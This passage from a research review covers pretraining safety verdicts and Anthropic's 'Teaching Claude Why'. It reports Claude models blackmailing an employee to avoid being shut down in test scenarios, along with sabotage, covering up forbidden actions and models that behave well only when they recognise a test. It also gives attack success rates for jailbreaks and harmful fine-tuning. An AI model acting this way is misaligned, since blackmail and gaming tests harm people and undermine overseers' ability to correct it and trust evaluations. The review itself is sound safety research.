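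Results were similar in the artificial world when the attacker forged a verdict of "safe". Attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time against models that learned to give verdicts only in post-training, and 7.6% of the time against models that learned in both pretraining and post-training. In a harder version, where compounds cause outcomes through an intermediate change in the body, the rates were 64.2% and 16.8%. A forged verdict evidently misleads a model less when the model has practised judging text since pretraining.

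A 20-character opening, about five tokens, is a mild attack compared with the longer openings in earlier experiments. A verdict every 100 words should also help against long harmful openings, but the main experiments did not test this. In smaller models, the spacing of the verdicts affected how often attacks that supplied an opening succeeded. The success rate was 21.2% with a verdict every 100 words, 39.4% with one every 300, and 33.0% with one every 1,000.

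Including verdicts in pretraining also made the model's own verdicts more accurate. The model trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the model trained on them only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms. The small classifier that wrote the training verdicts recognised 91.3% in a similar test, so the model had learned to judge text about as well as the classifier.

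A company could instead simply run the classifier on the model's answers. Like the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, the classifier would be unaffected by customers' fine-tuning, and it would add little to the cost of running a large model. Li and colleagues don't compare their method with this alternative. Their method might have an advantage if judging text during pretraining changes what a model tends to write, as well as when it stops. In the base models, the verdicts cut the rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%, which is some evidence of such a change, but stopping early could also explain that result.

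The verdicts otherwise did little to reduce the model's usefulness. Its average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense was 46.8%, compared with 47.6% without verdicts, and it was slightly more willing to answer ordinary requests. Those requests did not include harmless ones that sound dangerous, which are the most likely to be mistaken for harmful ones.

### How long the verdicts last

Li and colleagues assume that attackers can reach the model only through the developer's interfaces, by sending prompts or submitting data for fine-tuning. The developer keeps the weights. As precautions, it can mix about 30 of its own fine-tuning examples, with verdicts, into each customer's data and start every answer with the marker that opens a verdict.

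With these precautions, the model with verdicts in both stages had an attack success rate of 0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 7.0% after fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers. After harmful fine-tuning, the rates for SafeLM and the model without verdicts both rose above 75%, and SafeLM's rate stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam.

The model that learned verdicts only in post-training also withstood training on the mathematics data. During training on harmful data, however, it soon lost the habit of judging its answers, while the model that had practised in pretraining largely kept it. Both models used the same verdicts and had the same protection from the developer, so this comparison is some of the clearest evidence that pretraining can make a safety behaviour harder to remove.

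With at least one verdict per 100 words, 100 billion tokens contain several hundred million verdicts, far more than any set of fine-tuning examples. Elasticity alone could explain why behaviour learned from so much data lasts longer, so the result isn't evidence that early training is special in itself. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, the researchers would have to put the same number of verdicts into a late stage of training. They do suggest labelling only the later part of the pretraining text, though to save money.

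The habit also depends heavily on the two precautions, which anyone who downloads the weights can skip. When the researchers left them out, the attack success rate was 20.8% instead of 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 79.5% instead of 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning. Adding a short hint about the next segment to each verdict made supplied openings almost useless to attackers, but the rate was still 33.5% after fine-tuning on mathematics without the precautions.

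Even after 100 billion tokens of practice at writing safety verdicts, the model becomes about as unsafe as an ordinary model when it omits them. Pretraining made the habit of judging more durable, but safe behaviour still depends on a few tokens at known places. This is partly an advantage for a company that hosts its own model, because software can check for the verdicts and stop an answer when one is missing.

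It is unclear whether these results hold for much larger models. Li and colleagues found the same ranking of methods at four sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But the model that learned verdicts only in post-training became much better at judging safety as it grew, so adding verdicts to pretraining may help large models less. Their post-training used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas many developers follow it with long reinforcement learning, which could weaken the habit of judging safety or teach the model to write "safe" regardless of the text. The verdicts also cover only harm that is visible in a short passage, and an AI agent that deceives its users over many steps might never write a hundred words that a classifier would flag.

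The compute needed to label the text is a further obstacle. Li and colleagues' software used about 3,200 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens, so at that rate a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take about 320,000 GPU-hours.

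## Teaching Claude the reasons for its behaviour

In fictional tests where they acted as agents, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people, a kind of harm that judging short passages can miss. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to train this behaviour away and checked whether each also improved Claude's conduct in situations unlike the training data.

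### Where the blackmail came from

In one version of the test, Claude works as an agent with access to a company's emails and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the system Claude runs on. Claude can accept the decision or threaten to reveal the affair. Other versions give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work.

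Kutasov and colleagues concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover this behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. When the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and done what AI systems in such stories often do.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name, so its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. These results support the critics' premise that tendencies from pretraining remain after post-training, at least in situations that the safety training didn't cover. The evidence is indirect, though, because no experiment traced the behaviour to particular pretraining text.

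### Training on the test and training on advice

The obvious remedy was to train on cases resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. For a second dataset, they generated the answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI agents, then removed those instructions before training. These answers contained more reasoning about ethics, but the model made the same choice as in the first dataset.

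In a third dataset, called "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, says the decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. Claude drafted these answers, then revised them with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and explains why.

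The table shows how often Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot.

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good choices only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More cases of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

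The model resisted temptation in all the test-like transcripts, so the fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence that it learned more from reasons than from choices alone. Adding explanations to refusal examples had helped smaller models in a similar way. The reasons were part of the visible answer because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the separate reasoning the model does before answering.

Training on the advice format alone, without the final revision, gave a misalignment rate of 19%, hardly better than with no further training. The revision could have improved the ethical reasoning, the judgement or simply the quality of the answers, and the experiment does not separate these.

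### Good scores without good conduct elsewhere

Anthropic also runs an automated assessment that covers a much wider range of bad behaviour than the honeypots. Training on cases like the honeypots did not improve results on it. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on ten times and nearly thirty times as many tokens of honeypot-like cases.

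This contrast is evidence of how deep the models' dispositions go, which the honeypot scores alone could not reveal. Two models that each misbehave 1% of the time look equally safe on that test. But a model that has become generally unwilling to put its own goals above people's legitimate decisions should also behave better in other scenarios, while one that has only learned what to do when it finds compromising emails should improve only there, as happened with the models trained on test-like cases.

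Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Of these, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on cases like the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have had perfect scores on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good character because it was trained on similar cases. Comparisons between released models are less reliable than the experiments because Anthropic changed many other things between versions.

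The advice data was also more like the test than its format suggests. To produce it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action in its own interest) and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The power-grid example is about human oversight of automated systems, an issue close to the one in the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many datasets on the honeypots, which may have favoured datasets that happened to suit that test. The separate assessment is better evidence that the effect was broad.

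If the change was deep, a small amount of training can have a deep effect. Three million tokens is less than 1% of what Tice and colleagues used when they added documents about well-behaved AI at the end of pretraining. But Sonnet 4 had already learned to behave well in most conversations. The advice may have extended an existing character to new situations, which would take less data than creating one. This fits the view that post-training selects among characters the model already has, and here a small update had broad, beneficial effects.

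### The constitution as training text

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to teach the constitution more directly. They trained base models on synthetic documents, then on a general set of conversations so that the models could act as assistants. The documents included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, some of them critically. Others were stories about AI systems that behave as the constitution recommends.

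Training on a collection of over 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version that emphasised the stories more cut it from 65% to 19%. Neither the constitution nor the stories were aimed at the blackmail scenario. These models still misbehaved much more than those trained on advice, but they also started from a much higher rate, because this experiment began with base models and counted only blackmail.

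Models trained on the documents recalled more of the constitution and hallucinated less than models trained on the same material rewritten as question-and-answer conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents in pretraining, and that training it on answers about an unfamiliar subject may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

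Baines and colleagues' models kept endorsing a charter after they stopped acting on it. In the Claude experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers about values and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution, but models trained on more documents could have improved on all three measures for separate reasons. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap persisted even in Opus 4.5, so learning about Claude's character had not fully led the model to treat that character as its own.

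On its own, training on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that follow the constitution significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. The researchers later added about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. These stories reduced blackmail and other misaligned actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of them were about ordinary exchanges with users.

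Tice and colleagues had found fiction much less effective. The Claude stories included more about characters' reasons for acting. That may explain the difference, but so might the larger models or the follow-up training. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

### Whether the gains survived reinforcement learning

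Kutasov and colleagues tested whether later training would undo these improvements, using four versions of a model in Claude's smaller Haiku class. One had only general training. The other three were trained on the constitution documents, followed by general examples, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

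The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, as measured by the honeypots, the questions about the constitution and a lighter version of the automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents and reinforcement learning work well together.

This is a fairly easy test of durability, since the reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the earlier training had taught. It shows that good dispositions can last through compatible training, but not whether they would withstand training that rewards conflicting behaviour. Developers worry more about long training on programming and other tasks, where a model can earn rewards by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it.

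The researchers also varied the reinforcement learning. They took ordinary conversations with harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more complex developer instructions, leaving the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, but models trained on these conversations still improved faster on the honeypots. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the effect substantial in its introduction but small, though significant, in its detailed results. Either way, it suggests that safety training limited to plain conversations had failed to carry over to agents partly because they work in a different format.

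### Disagreement about how well alignment training generalises

In December 2026, seven months after that study, Lindsey was more pessimistic. Writing on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, he said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The assessment comes from a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, though it draws on the experience of a team that investigates Claude's failures. Lindsey mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model from Opus 4.5 onward, so they had evidently not prevented all serious misbehaviour. The incidents do not show how much worse the models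 would have behaved without these methods.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training generalised well and another didn't, and they needed many attempts to find the one that did. They also acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one problem, training a model for about 30 minutes at a time and trying to improve its scores on several public tests. The best methods also improved results on a test that the agents had not used, in conversations with an automated auditor, and on models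 up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

Training aimed at test scores can therefore generalise. Using several tests may help, because a trick that works on only one of them gets less reward. But generalising from training against deception to a new test of deception is a smaller step than generalising from giving advice to acting well as an agent. The word "well-characterized" in the title also matters, because developers cannot build tests for failures they have not thought of.

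### Broader training and models that recognise tests

If narrow training generalises poorly, developers could train on a wider range of situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes scenarios about decisions that current training rarely covers, such as whether to evade human control or how to use great power. It also recommends varying details that should not affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the prompt.

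The essay compares this to teaching a neural network to recognise forks. A network trained only on forks with three to five tines may fail on one with two, even if it has seen many forks of every material from every angle. Likewise, training a model on a million polite refusals in conversation may not teach it what to do when it could copy itself to another computer.

One reader objected that Anthropic had already tried something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at recognising tests. The essay's author agreed and called it "really bad news for alignment in general". Training gives a model the same reward whether it learns to be honest all the time or only when someone is checking.

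Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If training taught it only to recognise nine tests out of ten, when before it recognised none, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 20% to 2%, even though its behaviour in real situations had not changed.

The case of Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence against broad training than it first appears, because the scenarios Anthropic used resembled its test in structure. The essay suggests that these examples were easy to identify because they were too few and too alike. More varied examples might not share an obvious giveaway. But another reader pointed out that nobody knows how to define the range of situations a language model can face, so developers cannot easily tell when their training covers it.

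The advice dataset may avoid this problem. Conversations in which a user asks for help with a dilemma look like ordinary use, so training on them gives a model little practice at spotting honeypots. The dataset's success suggests that principles taught in familiar settings can generalise broadly, without developers having to stage every dangerous situation. However, Kutasov and colleagues do not report how often the trained models recognised the tests, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

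Developers can look for test awareness in what a model writes, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for translating hidden states into text. One model describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

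Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven evaluations, the model's written output never mentioned such awareness. The method also gave a positive result about 4% of the time on ordinary use, so a rate just above 5% could be mostly noise. Its results changed as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model's awareness directly, which is better evidence that the method detects something real.
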